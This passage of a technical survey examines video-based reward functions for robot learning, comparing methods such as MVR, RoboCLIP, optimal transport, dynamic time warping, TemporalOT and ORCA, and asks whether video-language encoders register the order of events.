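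RoboCLIP used the same ViCLIP model as MVR in these experiments, so the gap between them can't come from the encoder. It may come from how often each method gives feedback, because RoboCLIP gives one score per episode and MVR rewards every step. MVR also did well with S3D, RoboCLIP's original encoder, and scored 794 ± 57 on running. The original RoboCLIP program, which combines S3D with PPO, scored only 8 on the same task, even with the task reward. How a method turns video scores into rewards, and which algorithm learns from them, can evidently matter far more than the choice between these two encoders.

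MVR's video term was no use without the task reward. Returns stayed below 10 on all four tasks that the researchers tried. The term's sign may be part of the reason. Since $f$ lies between −1 and 1, the term lies between about −2.13 and −0.13, so the agent receives a negative reward at every step. These episodes end early if the robot falls, so falling quickly gives the smallest total penalty. The return of 8 on the standing task fits this explanation, because a robot that stayed upright and still would earn close to 1 per step. Adding a constant to make the term positive would show whether the encoder's output is really so uninformative.

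With the task reward included, the lowest weight on the video term, 0.01, seemed to work best for running. At that weight, the term can change the reward by at most 0.02 per step, or 20 points over an episode of 1,000 steps. It might steer the agent toward a better gait early in training, when the agent earns little for speed, but the 101-point gain on running could also be chance.

Several other results from the same paper make chance a serious possibility:

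- Another comparison in the paper lists MVR's return on running as 581 ± 210 instead of 749 ± 57, which is below the 648 for the task reward alone.
- With a different learning algorithm, SAC, agents scored 280 on running with MVR and 299 without it. With a third, Simba, they scored 818 with it and 741 without.
- With a single fixed camera, the return on running was between 568 and 875, depending on the camera's position. That range is three times as large as MVR's gain over the task reward.

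The gain on walking is larger, at 417 points, and MVR's walking results barely varied between runs. But the results of the agents without a video term varied by 299 points, so some of those agents probably learned to walk well too.

### Other tests on humanoid motion

A few other studies from 2025 and 2026 use video to judge how a simulated body moves, but none uses video-text similarity as the reward. In *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a generative model takes videos of a simulated human body with 700 muscles and produces a written critique of its movements. A language model then rewrites the reward code. As in MVR, the video is used to judge the behavior, while the reward is a function of the state. On flat, sloping and rough ground, the body walked farther in ten seconds than with a hand-written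 reward or a method that judges separate frames, though distance is again an indirect measure of gait. A simulated ostrich did slightly worse than with a hand-written reward.

*NIL* (Albaba, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates a video of a humanoid walking and rewards the robot for matching it. One part of the reward uses a video encoder to compare the latest eight frames of the robot's video with those of the generated one. Another compares the robot's outline in single frames, and a third penalizes jerky or unstable movement. The table shows how far the learned gait was from motion-capture data, so lower is better.

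| Parts of the reward | Distance from motion capture |
|---|---|
| Video, outline and penalties | 46.4 |
| Video and outline | 44.9 |
| Outline and penalties | 54.3 |
| Video only | 56.8 |
| Video and penalties | 82.9 |
| Penalties only | 93.5 |
| Outline only | 101.6 |

Alone, the video score produced a much more natural walk than the outline score, although the robot was jittery and stopped midway. But adding penalties made the video score's result worse and the outline score's far better. The video encoder's effect depends so much on the other reward terms that it is hard to assign it a fixed share of the credit. Both scores also compare the robot's video with the generated one moment by moment, so the generated video supplies the rhythm even when the comparison uses single frames.

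Asking a generative model to rate the gait carries a different risk. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) had four such models rate clips of a simulated humanoid for how good its movement looked. Jerkier clips got higher ratings, with an average correlation of 0.66. The researchers suspect that the models interpret large limb movements as confident walking. In training, each clip has 12 frames, which can show changes of speed if they are close enough together, so the problem probably lies in what the models have learned. The prompt may also contribute, because it covered knee use, symmetry and balance but not smoothness.

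When Fu and colleagues added only this rating to the task reward, joint acceleration rose by 136%. However, the program requested a rating only once every 200,000 steps and added the same value to every step until the next one. Such a reward can't make one movement score higher than another. The researchers point out that it only changes how much the agent gains by staying upright.

Rhythm can also get lost when a model translates a video into explicit rules. In one experiment in *Video2STL* (2026), a model was given a video of a dog running on a treadmill and proposed 11 temporal logic rules for a robot's gait. The researchers left out the rule that relied on periodic leg motion because their reward code could not detect such motion. Four of the other ten rules passed a check against recordings of a trotting robot.

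*Learning Diverse Humanoid Tasks via Synthetic Video Scenarios without Real World Data* (2026) generates a video from a text prompt, converts the movement into a reference motion for the robot, and trains a policy to track that motion. This avoids the need for an encoder to recognize a gait. The reference motion includes the rhythm, so the quality of the rhythm depends on the video generator and the conversion.

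## Subtasks that must be done in order

Tracking a reference motion moment by moment works well for a gait, because rhythm is part of the goal. For most chores, the robot needs to reach every subgoal in the demonstrated order, but it can do so at any pace. If the person in a demonstration video hesitates before picking up a stick and pushing a bottle with it, the robot should copy the two steps but not the hesitation.

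Huey and colleagues derive two requirements for a reward from this. An attempt that completes the subgoals in the right order must receive a higher reward than one that completes them in the wrong order, and an attempt that completes more subgoals must receive a higher reward than one that completes fewer. They then compare several ways of matching an episode to a demonstration. Four of these use the same distances between the embedding of each episode frame and that of each demonstration frame, so the image encoder stays the same and only the aggregation rule changes.

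For example, a demonstration might have three frames, A, B and C. The distance between an episode frame and a demonstration frame is 0 if they show the same subgoal and 2.3 if they don't.

### Optimal transport ignores order

Optimal transport measures how different two distributions are by the cheapest way to turn one into the other, like moving earth from heaps into holes. Here the $T$ frames of the episode are the heaps, each with a weight of $1/T$, and the $J$ frames of the demonstration are the holes, each with room for $1/J$. A plan $\mu$ specifies how much weight goes from episode frame $o_t$ to demonstration frame $\tilde{o}_j$. The program looks for the plan with the lowest total distance:

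$$\mu^* = \arg\min_{\mu} \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{J} d(o_t, \tilde{o}_j)\,\mu_{t,j}, \qquad \sum_j \mu_{t,j} = \tfrac{1}{T}, \quad \sum_t \mu_{t,j} = \tfrac{1}{J}$$

Each frame then earns minus its share of the cost:

$$r_t = -\sum_{j} d(o_t, \tilde{o}_j)\,\mu^*_{t,j}$$

Solving the optimal transport problem exactly is slow, and the agent needs a solution for every episode. *Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013) adds a term that favors spread-out transport plans. The solution can then be computed by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix, which is several orders of magnitude faster.

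Optimal transport fixes one fault of summed frame scores, which is that an agent can score well by holding one good pose. An agent that stays in pose A produces the episode AAA, but only a third of the episode's weight can be matched to A. The rest must be matched to B and C, which brings the total transport cost to 1.53.

The order of the frames still has no effect. For both ABC and CBA, the optimal plan matches each frame with the identical frame in the demonstration, for a total distance of zero, so both episodes get the same reward. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which the demonstration waits in one place and then moves to another. An agent that moves to the second place immediately and then returns to the first gets the same reward as one that follows the demonstration.

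The reward for an action also depends on what happens later. If two episodes begin identically and then diverge, their best plans can differ, and so can the rewards for their shared beginning. Standard learning algorithms are designed for rewards that stay the same when the same action is taken in the same state, so this may make training less stable.

*Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes what an agent can learn from such a reward. In one Meta-World task, a robot arm has to pick up a basketball and put it in a basket. The agent instead swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved the empty gripper to the basket. It quickly learned to grasp the ball when the researchers used only the first part of the demonstration, so grasping wasn't the difficulty. But when it lifted the ball during exploration, it usually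 dropped it soon afterwards or failed to carry it to the basket, so it earned less reward in the later frames than it did by moving the empty gripper there.

This result is partly due to the encoder, which should place a frame with an empty gripper at the basket far from one with the ball there. If its embeddings reflected the missing ball, the shortcut would earn less reward.

Liu and colleagues kept a reward that ignores the order of frames and changed the discount factor instead. Training begins with a low factor, so early frames dominate the return. Once the agent can follow the first $k$ steps of the demonstration, the factor becomes $0.2^{1/k}$, which is 0.85 for 10 steps and 0.98 for 100, so later rewards count more as the agent progresses. To measure progress, the program matches each frame of the episode to the most similar demonstration frame and finds the longest increasing subsequence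 of these matches. If the matches are frames 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5 and 7, that subsequence has five frames. With ten demonstrations per task, this schedule beat ordinary optimal transport on all nine tasks tested.

### Dynamic time warping allows stalling

Dynamic time warping pairs the two videos in sequence. The first frames must match each other, the last frames must match each other, and the pairing may never go backwards in either video. It may pause, though, so one demonstration frame can match many episode frames. The lowest cost of matching the first $t$ frames of the episode with the first $j$ of the demonstration is

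$$D_{t,j} = d(o_t, \tilde{o}_j) + \min\{D_{t-1,j},\; D_{t,j-1},\; D_{t-1,j-1}\}$$

This rule distinguishes the two orders. ABC still has a cost of 0, but CBA has a cost of 4.6 because the rule matches its first frame, C, with A and its last frame, A, with C. Pace doesn't affect the cost, so AABBCC also has a cost of 0.

But the freedom to pause can give the robot a higher reward for stalling than for finishing the task. Suppose the robot needs two frames to get from B to C, and these frames, labelled N, look like neither. An episode ABNNCC completes the task at a cost of 4.6. If the robot instead stops at B, as in ABBBBB, only the last frame is wrong and the cost is 2.3. Huey and colleagues observed this stalling in training, where an agent that had to pull a lever got stuck at an intermediate subgoal.

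### TemporalOT assumes equal timing

TemporalOT, the method of Fu and colleagues, keeps optimal transport but restricts the plan to pairs of frames from about the same time. In its simplest form, frame $t$ may match frame $j$ only if

$$|t - j| \le k$$

and the researchers set $k$ to 10. They also made the distances less noisy by comparing three consecutive frames at a time:

$$\hat{d}(o_t, \tilde{o}_j) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{h=0}^{2} d(o_{t+h}, \tilde{o}_{j+h})$$

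On nine Meta-World tasks with two demonstrations each and no task reward, agents succeeded in 61.1% of trials with TemporalOT, compared with 35.5% for ordinary optimal transport at the same discount factor. Liu and colleagues' schedule performed about as well as ordinary optimal transport, at 35.9%. Removing either TemporalOT's time restriction or its three-frame comparison made results worse.

Fu and colleagues state that the method assumes the agent moves at roughly the speed of the demonstration. They tested this by keeping only every second, third or fourth frame. On the basketball task, success fell from 94.4% to 91.8%, 77.2% and 43.8% respectively. Some of the decline may come from losing the information in the dropped frames rather than from the change of speed.

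A constant difference in speed is easy to correct by stretching the permitted band of matches, as Huey and colleagues did in their comparison. Uneven timing is harder to correct. Suppose an episode has six frames, and the first two may match only subgoal A, the next two only B and the last two only C. An agent that reaches C in the third frame and stays there (ABCCCC) has three frames in the wrong place and earns −1.15. An agent that spends two frames each on A and B but never reaches C (AABBNN) has only two wrong frames and earns −0.77. The unfinished attempt earns more because the rule requires equal time at each subgoal.

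### ORCA tracks ordered coverage

ORCA, short for ordered coverage alignment, is the alternative that Huey and colleagues propose. It treats every frame of the demonstration as a subgoal and turns each distance into a score between 0 and 1:

$$P_{t,j} = e^{-\lambda\, d(o_t, \tilde{o}_j)}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a match in the example scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0.1. Let $C_{t,j}$ be the coverage of the first $j$ subgoals by time $t$, which ORCA interprets as the probability that the agent has reached them all in order. The program computes it recursively:

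$$C_{t,j} = \max\big(P_{t,j}\,C_{t,j-1},\; C_{t-1,j}\big)$$

The term $C_{t-1,j}$ preserves what the agent has already achieved. The product is how well the current frame matches subgoal $j$ times how well the agent has covered the earlier subgoals. A perfect match with subgoal C therefore counts for little if the agent hasn't been to A and B. The first subgoal has no earlier subgoals, so its coverage is the best match so far. The table shows the calculation for both orders.

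| Episode | Frame | Coverage of A | Coverage of A, B | Coverage of A, B, C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ABC | B | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ABC | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CBA | C | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CBA | B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CBA | A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The rewards sum to 1.11 for ABC and 0.03 for CBA. In the last column, the reward is

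$$r_t = C_{t,J-1}\,P_{t,J}$$

which is the coverage of everything before the final subgoal times the current match with it. Here this equals the coverage of all three subgoals, but the two differ once the agent leaves C. Coverage never falls, so an agent rewarded for coverage alone could touch the goal once and wander off. With the formula above it has to stay.

The next table shows the totals for six-frame episodes under all four rules, without the entropy term and with the same strict time restriction for TemporalOT as before. Higher totals are better, but they are comparable only within a column.

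| Episode | What the agent does | Optimal transport | Time warping | TemporalOT | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCCCC | Finishes early and stays | −0.77 | 0 | −1.15 | 4.11 |
| ABNNCC | Needs two frames to get from B to C | −0.77 | −4.6 | −1.15 | 2.31 |
| AABBCC | Finishes at an even pace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.22 |
| ABBBBB | Stalls at B | −1.15 | −2.3 | −1.15 | 0.51 |
| AABBNN | Never reaches C | −0.77 | −4.6 | −0.77 | 0.42 |
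| CCBBAA | Goes in reverse | 0 | −9.2 | −1.53 | 0.06 |

Only ORCA ranks all three completed attempts above all three failures.

ORCA doesn't forbid the wrong order, however. Suppose the demonstration shows a robot switching off a machine (S) and then repairing it (M). An agent that starts the repair with the power on, switches it off and then resumes the repair (MSMM) earns 2.20. An agent that waits for the first timestep and then does both subtasks in order (NSMM) earns only 2.11. ORCA checks whether the right sequence occurs somewhere in the episode, and any other actions only use up time. That is enough for reaching subgoals in order, but not for following a safety protocol, where a reward machine could end the episode at the first violation.

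### Results with misaligned demonstrations

Huey and colleagues trained agents on ten Meta-World tasks, using one demonstration per task. They kept the first fifth of the demonstration at its original speed and sped up the rest five to tenfold. In the standard version of ORCA, the agent trains with TemporalOT's reward for the first half of the steps and with ORCA's for the second half. They also included a simple tracker that moves to the next subgoal once a frame matches the current one closely enough.

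The table gives the average return as a fraction of the expert policy's return for Meta-World, and the average number of successful steps out of 120 for the humanoid.

| Reward | Meta-World, misaligned | Meta-World, aligned | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.7 |
| Threshold tracker | 0.16 | 0.26 | 10.4 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.6 |
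| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.7 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.1 |
| RoboCLIP | Failed on every task | 0.05 | 11.9 |

ORCA's large lead with misaligned demonstrations comes from about half of the tasks. Five tasks, including opening a door and pushing a bottle with a stick, account for 90% of its total score. On three others (block insertion, cylinder pushing and basketball), it scored 0.04 or less. The tracker also accounts for order but did far worse, so accounting for order isn't sufficient. A hard threshold gives the agent no credit for subgoals beyond the one it is stuck on.

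The aligned results suggest that uneven timing hurt optimal transport more than ignoring order did. With matching speeds, it scored 0.47, close to ORCA's 0.57 and no worse than TemporalOT. With uneven speeds, it fell to 0.04, although it ignores order in both cases. This is probably because every demonstration frame gets the same share of the episode, so a sped-up part of the demonstration counts for very little.

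TemporalOT clearly beat optimal transport in its own paper but had no advantage over it here. One plausible explanation is that Huey and colleagues gave the three-frame comparison to every rule that uses frame distances, so that even plain optimal transport was sensitive to order over very short stretches. They also used one demonstration instead of two, and counted every successful step instead of checking for success only at the end.

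In the humanoid tasks, the agent had to stand while raising either arm, holding both out to the sides, or lowering both. The demonstrations consisted of ten images interpolated between the starting pose and the goal. Pretraining with TemporalOT's reward hurt ORCA on average here, because the agent had learned almost nothing from it. ORCA's improvement over optimal transport, which did better than TemporalOT on these tasks, is about threefold. The abstract reports a 6.6-fold improvement over the best frame-level matching method, but that figure compares ORCA with TemporalOT.

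None of these experiments measures order directly. The humanoid counts as successful if it is standing with its arms near the goal pose, which one frame can show. In Meta-World, order matters only when the task can't be completed out of order. The results show that ORCA's reward is easier to learn from when timing is uneven, but they don't show that agents would follow the order if they could complete the task without it.

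### Why RoboCLIP failed

RoboCLIP failed on all ten tasks with misaligned demonstrations, even though it receives the whole video, which could help with ordered subtasks. Uneven timing can't be the main reason, because it also failed on nine of the ten tasks with aligned demonstrations. The exception was closing a door, where it scored 0.47 but varied widely between runs.

Huey and colleagues report in their appendix that they kept the S3D encoder, the demonstration video as the goal, and the single score at the end of each episode. However, they computed the score as a cosine similarity instead of the dot product used by Sontakke and colleagues. They trained with SAC instead of PPO because of software compatibility problems, while the other Meta-World agents learned with DrQ-v2. They also evaluated the final policy, whereas the original paper reports the checkpoint with the highest task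 reward.

Any of these differences could lower RoboCLIP's score. The sparse reward may well contribute too, since every other method in the comparison gives feedback at each step. The failure is good evidence that this version of RoboCLIP is a poor way to train an agent on these tasks, but weak evidence about whether S3D represents the order of events. Determining that requires tests of the encoder itself.

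*TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that RoboCLIP failed on almost all of the eight Meta-World tasks tested, this time with sentences as goals. When the task was to close a window, the arm approached the window but didn't close it. In the original RoboCLIP paper, some agents likewise reached the right object without finishing the task.

### What the aggregation rule can and cannot fix

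In Meta-World, ORCA computes its distances with a frozen ResNet50, an image encoder trained only to classify photographs, without videos or captions. A reward can therefore express the order of subtasks without a video encoder, as long as each subtask is recognizable in single frames and the aggregation rule keeps track of what came before.

The rule can't account for details that the image encoder doesn't capture. In one example from Fu and colleagues, an agent had to move a brown block into a hole in a table of nearly the same color, but it copied the arm's movement and left the block behind. In other failed attempts, the arm made roughly the right movement but didn't grasp the door handle or the stick. Huey and colleagues report similar failures with ORCA and suspect that the distances reflect the arm's overall position more than details such as whether the gripper lines up with the object.

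A larger encoder doesn't necessarily help. With TemporalOT, ResNet50 did better than the smaller ResNet18, but the much larger ResNet152 did no better than ResNet50. For the humanoid, unmodified encoders were too noisy for any of the matching rules to work. The researchers trained a network on 9,038 images to predict the positions of the robot's joints and used the differences between predicted positions as distances. They also reduced the reward for images unlike the training data, because the network tended to predict an upright pose for a falling robot, and added a separate reward for standing. The humanoid results are therefore weak evidence of what a general-purpose encoder can do.

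Weak distances also explain why ORCA sometimes skips a step. In the Stick-Push task, without pretraining and with an aligned demonstration, the agent ignored the stick, went straight for the bottle and scored zero. The arm starts close to the stick, so the early frames already resemble the demonstration frames in which the robot grasps the stick, and the agent gets partial credit for a grasp it hasn't made.

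The example with A, B and C overstates how much reward the agent loses by taking such a shortcut. The cosine distance can't exceed 2, so with $\lambda = 1$ the lowest possible score for a frame is about 0.14. The distance between two frames of the same scene is probably much smaller than 2. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, a missed subgoal still scores 0.90, which reduces the agent's later reward by only a tenth. A larger $\lambda$ would penalize omissions more, but it would also make the reward harder to find, because the scores of all the subgoals are multiplied.

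Pretraining with TemporalOT helped because that reward makes the agent spend equal time on each part of the demonstration. The pretrained agent was slow and didn't pick up the stick either, but it had learned to attempt each part. With ORCA's reward, the agent then learned to grasp the stick quickly and push the bottle, and its score rose to 0.48. Pretraining helps only if the demonstration suits TemporalOT at least partly, and the humanoid demonstrations did not.

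ORCA also needs someone to record a demonstration, and Huey and colleagues warn that the policy will fail if the demonstration contains a subgoal the robot can't reach. That could easily happen with a video of a person, whose hands can do things a gripper can't.

### Stages from labelled frames or generated images

A description of each stage could replace part of the demonstration. Choi, Jeong and Han (2026), in *Subgoals as Compass*, divide an expert's attempt into 20 stages, describe each in words and label two example frames per stage. The program combines CLIP's text scores with similarity to the labelled frames to estimate the probability $p(n \mid o)$ that frame $o$ belongs to stage $n$. The reward is

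$$r(o) = \sum_{n=1}^{20} w_n\, p(n \mid o)$$

with weights that rise from 0 for the first stage to 19 for the last. If a frame resembles none of the examples, it earns nothing.

In a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, agents trained with this reward succeeded almost every time within a million steps. Agents learned nothing useful from CLIP similarity to a description of the goal alone, or from a weighted sum of similarities to descriptions of all the stages. The labelled examples therefore seem to matter more than the list of stages.

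The reward still depends on a single frame, so it increases toward later stages without checking that the agent has been through the earlier ones. In the grid world, the environment enforces the order because the agent needs the key to open the door. When Choi and colleagues tried the method on a humanoid that had to get up from the floor, the agent didn't learn the task, partly because the filter let through irrelevant poses that resembled the examples.

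TeViR does keep a record of progress, and it gets its subgoals from a video generator. Given the first camera image and a sentence such as "Close a drawer", the generator produces a sequence of eight images. A marker shows how far along this sequence the agent has come. Whenever the current frame is similar enough to the image at the marker, the marker advances by one. At each step, the program finds the most similar generated image among those before the marker and rewards the agent for two things, the similarity itself and the position of that image in the sequence:

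$$r_t = \mathrm{sim}(o_t, \hat{o}_{h}) + 0.125\,h + b_t + e_t$$

Here $h$ is the position of the best-matching image, $b_t$ is a bonus of 1 if the frame resembles the last generated image, and $e_t$ is a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. A frame that resembles a later intermediate image earns no credit for it until the marker reaches that image, which discourages the agent from skipping steps. But a frame that resembles the last image earns $b_t$ wherever the marker is. This bonus is larger than the whole position term, so an agent that finds a shortcut to a similar-looking final frame still gets a large reward.

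This tracker resembles the one that scored only 0.16 in the misaligned test, yet TeViR did well on all eight tasks that Chen and colleagues tried without task reward. TeViR uses only eight subgoals, views from three cameras, a threshold and camera weights chosen for each task, and the exploration bonus. Most of its tasks are also simple ones, such as pressing a handle or closing a window, where the last image is enough to judge success. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters most.

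The generator also doesn't remove the need for demonstrations, since Chen and colleagues trained it on 30 expert videos per task and camera view. Wang and colleagues' method, GenReward, can use a generator without such training, and its generated videos worked as well as real ones on a simulated walking task. But uneven timing can still lower GenReward's score.

Errors in the generated sequence can mislead TeViR's agent. Chen and colleagues replaced some images with irrelevant ones or ones from the wrong moment. With one wrong image in eight, success fell from 100% to 87% at pressing a handle and from 97% to 57% at closing a window. With two wrong images, it fell to 27% and 33%, respectively. The agent relies on the intermediate images, but the test mixed irrelevant images with misplaced ones, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from the wrong order.

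## Whether video-language encoders register the order of events

ORCA can reward subtasks in the right order because its matching rule tracks them outside the encoder. A video-language reward has no such rule and compares one embedding of the whole episode with one embedding of the goal, so any information about order has to be in those two vectors. Some encoders discard the order of the frames by design, while others could represent it but their training didn't require it.

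### Averaging the frames

The simplest way to embed a video is to embed every frame with an image encoder and average the results. Write $x_t$ for the embedding of frame $t$, $v$ for the average and $g$ for the embedding of the text. The dot product of the text with the video is then

$$g \cdot v = g \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g \cdot x_t$$

which is the average of the frame scores. If all episodes have the same length, an agent that receives this number at the end has the same best policy as one that receives every frame score without discounting. It just gets feedback less often. Any goal that a sum of frame scores cannot express is equally out of reach for this video score.

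Cosine similarity behaves slightly differently because it also divides by the length of $v$. If the text and frame embeddings all have length 1, then

$$\cos(g, v) = \frac{1}{\|v\|} \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g \cdot x_t, \qquad \|v\|^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_s \cdot x_t$$

The average has length 1 if all frames are identical and gets shorter as they become more varied, so dividing by its length favors varied episodes. In the running example, holding one pose scores 0.30, while running, which alternates between two poses, has an average frame score of 0.29. If the two poses have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, the length $\|v\|$ is about 0.95 and running scores 0.306, more than holding one pose. At a cosine of 0.9, running scores 0.298, which is less. The division rewards only variety, so a robot that holds one pose for the first half of the episode and the other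 for the second half scores exactly as much as one that runs.

Averaging frame embeddings remains common because it works well for finding videos that match a description. In *Static Content First, Dynamics on Top*, Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026) trained several CLIP-based methods on the same frames. On MSR-VTT, a benchmark whose queries mostly describe what is visible, averaging ranked the right video first for 43.4% of queries. Adding a transformer, a network that combines information across frames and marks their positions, raised the share only to 44.2%. On Something-Something queries about actions, such as pushing something from left to right, the transformer raised the share from 51.9% to 78.5%.

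Even a transformer can have trouble with nearly identical frames. In a related model, Oyama and colleagues first subtracted the clip's average from each frame, so the transformer received only the differences between frames. This raised the result on the action queries from 75.3% to 82.2%.

The text encoder can also lose order. RoboCLIP's text encoder ignores word order, so a better video encoder alone would not help RoboCLIP with ordered subtasks described in words.

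### Why training need not teach order

Contrastive training makes an encoder learn order only if ignoring order causes mistakes. Suppose a video shows a man opening a door and then picking up a towel, and the batch contains both the right caption and a copy with the two events swapped. An encoder that is blind to order gives both captions the same similarity $s$, so the probability of the right one is

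$$\frac{e^{s/\tau}}{e^{s/\tau} + e^{s/\tau} + \dots} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

and the loss for this video can't fall below $\log 2$, or about 0.69. To reduce it further, the encoder has to learn which event came first. But an ordinary batch almost never contains a swapped copy, so the same order-blind encoder can bring the loss close to zero by recognizing the door and the towel.

Bagad, Tapaswi and Snoek (*Test of Time*, 2023) suggest this explanation for why video-language models handle time poorly. Standard benchmarks don't reveal the weakness, since most of their questions don't depend on order either. Bagad and colleagues cite a finding by Buch and colleagues that a model given one carefully chosen frame often outperformed video-language models on benchmarks such as MSR-VTT. A reward designer can therefore learn very little from a high score on such a benchmark about whether the encoder would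 detect subtasks in the wrong order.

### Before and after

Bagad and colleagues tested the models themselves on 180 pairs of synthetic videos and captions. In each video, two colored shapes appear one after the other, and the caption states their order, as in "A red circle appears before a yellow circle". The model has to choose between the right caption and one with the two events swapped, or between the right video and one in the opposite order. In a control task, the videos show a single event, so the model only has to recognize it. The table gives accuracy in percent, and random guessing would score 50.

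| Model | Control: choosing the caption | Control: choosing the video | Order: choosing the caption | Order: choosing the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP4Clip | 49.4 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 49.4 |
| CLIP2Video | 100.0 | 97.8 | 47.8 | 52.3 |
| CenterCLIP | 91.7 | 97.2 | 46.1 | 51.1 |
| VideoCLIP | 87.1 | 66.7 | 51.1 | 48.3 |
| Frozen in Time | 97.8 | 100.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| VindLU | 98.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
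| BridgeFormer | 100.0 | 97.2 | 51.1 | 42.2 |

CLIP4Clip also failed the control task, so its result isn't evidence of a specific problem with time. The other six models mostly recognized the shapes but did no better than chance at identifying their order.

VideoCLIP is the closest of these models to RoboCLIP, because it uses S3D features and was trained on the same HowTo100M videos. It has extra layers and a different text encoder, so its result doesn't apply directly to RoboCLIP. Colored shapes are also very unlike narrated cooking videos, but VideoCLIP did just as badly with real footage. On four datasets of everyday activities, it chose the caption with the right order between 47.1% and 53.7% of the time.

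The remedy that Bagad and colleagues propose is to add the missing wrong captions. They join two clips from the same video, join their captions with "before" or "after", and continue training VideoCLIP on the result. Let $u$ be the embedding of the joined video, $t$ that of its caption, $t'$ those of the other captions in the batch, and a bar the version with the two events swapped. With all the added terms switched on, the loss for choosing the caption is

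$$-\log \frac{e^{u \cdot t}}{e^{u \cdot t} + \sum_{t'} e^{u \cdot t'} + e^{u \cdot \bar{t}} + \sum_{t'} e^{u \cdot \bar{t}'}}$$

A matching term does the same for choosing the video. Each clip still plays forwards in the swapped videos, so the model can't succeed by spotting backwards motion. Training changes only the upper layers and takes one to three hours on four older graphics cards. The table shows how often, in percent, the model preferred the right order on test videos.

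| Dataset | Original VideoCLIP | Joined clips, no swapped versions | Joined clips with swapped versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPO | 48.1 | 46.5 | 66.5 |
| ActivityNet | 49.6 | 59.7 | 85.7 |
| Charades | 47.1 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Charades-Ego | 53.7 | 60.1 | 68.2 |

The swapped versions made a large difference on TEMPO and ActivityNet, but on Charades most of the improvement came without them, possibly because the model learned which orders are common. In household scenes, it could favor the caption in which somebody opens the fridge before taking out the milk, without using the video at all. That would raise its accuracy on Charades but would be useless in a reward, because the instruction stays the same from episode to episode and a preference for plausible sentences would add the same amount to every attempt.

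The training also transferred unevenly. After training on ActivityNet, the model scored 85.7% on that dataset's test videos but only 52.5% on the synthetic shapes, whereas training on Charades-Ego gave 85.6% on the shapes. The two joined clips are about 59 seconds apart on average in ActivityNet and 6 seconds apart in TEMPO. Bagad and colleagues found that order is easier to learn when the clips are far apart, probably because the scene has changed more between them. A robot's subtasks often follow each other closely in an unchanged scene, so TEMPO's 66.5% is probably the better guide to how accurately a reward model trained this way would judge their order.

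### Event order in real videos

Newer and larger encoders have done little better. *VideoComp* (Kim, Piergiovanni and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite the captions of multi-event videos with the events in a different order. For comparison, it included captions with one wrong action word. The table gives the percentage of ActivityNet videos for which each model preferred the correct caption.

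| Model | Events reordered | Action word replaced |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP4Clip | 51.2 | 60.2 |
| VideoCoCa | 53.1 | 64.3 |
| VideoPrism | 53.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.4 | 84.2 |
| New video CLIP model, before special training | 52.0 | 62.1 |
| New video CLIP model, after special training | 68.2 | 75.4 |

The reordering test has 280 examples, so its scores have a standard error of about 3 points. Even VideoPrism's 53.4% could be the result of guessing. The encoders did better on the test that replaces action words, so they connect the captions with what happens in the videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a generative model from 2024, did much better on both tests. It processes the video and both captions together, whereas an encoder compresses the video into one vector without access to the captions.

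The special training uses wrong captions made in the same way, and longer videos made by joining four short ones. Its main addition to the loss for a video $V$, a correct caption $C$ and a disrupted caption $C'$ is

$$\max\big(\mathrm{sim}(V, C') - \mathrm{sim}(V, C),\, 0\big)$$

This penalty disappears as soon as the correct caption scores even slightly higher than the wrong one. That is enough for the test, which counts only which caption scores higher. But in a reward, the size of the gap matters, because differences in lighting or arm position can easily outweigh a small bonus for the right order. On cooking videos, the same training raised accuracy only from 50.5% to 58.2%.

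Kim and colleagues did not include ViCLIP, the encoder in MVR, in this comparison. VideoPrism's result suggests that training on more video isn't enough by itself, but ViCLIP's result could be different.

Language models may contribute to the problem when they supply the text embeddings. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, embedded the captions from *Test of Time* with models trained only on text. The closest sentence to "a red square appears after a blue square" was usually "a blue square appears after a red square", which describes the opposite order. "A blue square appears before a red square", which means the same as the original, was farther away. The researchers averaged the features of all the words, which may have made word order matter less than it does elsewhere in these models.

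They also measured how far video encoders and language models agree on which examples are similar. When they replaced the captions in *VideoComp* with the reordered ones, agreement fell only slightly. It fell most for the video encoders that had agreed best with text, which hints that the better ones register some order. A text reward needs both the video and text encoders to register order, since a video embedding that records it is no help if the text embedding barely changes when the events are reordered.

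### Playback direction is an easier test

An encoder can be sensitive to motion and still miss the order of separate events. Suppose it averages features computed from pairs of neighboring frames. If the video plays backwards, every pair is reversed, and the embedding may change greatly. If two 50-frame events are swapped but each still plays forwards, 98 of the 99 pairs stay the same and the embedding hardly changes. Short scoring windows have the same weakness. An encoder can therefore pass a test with reversed videos and still be almost insensitive to the order of two subtasks.

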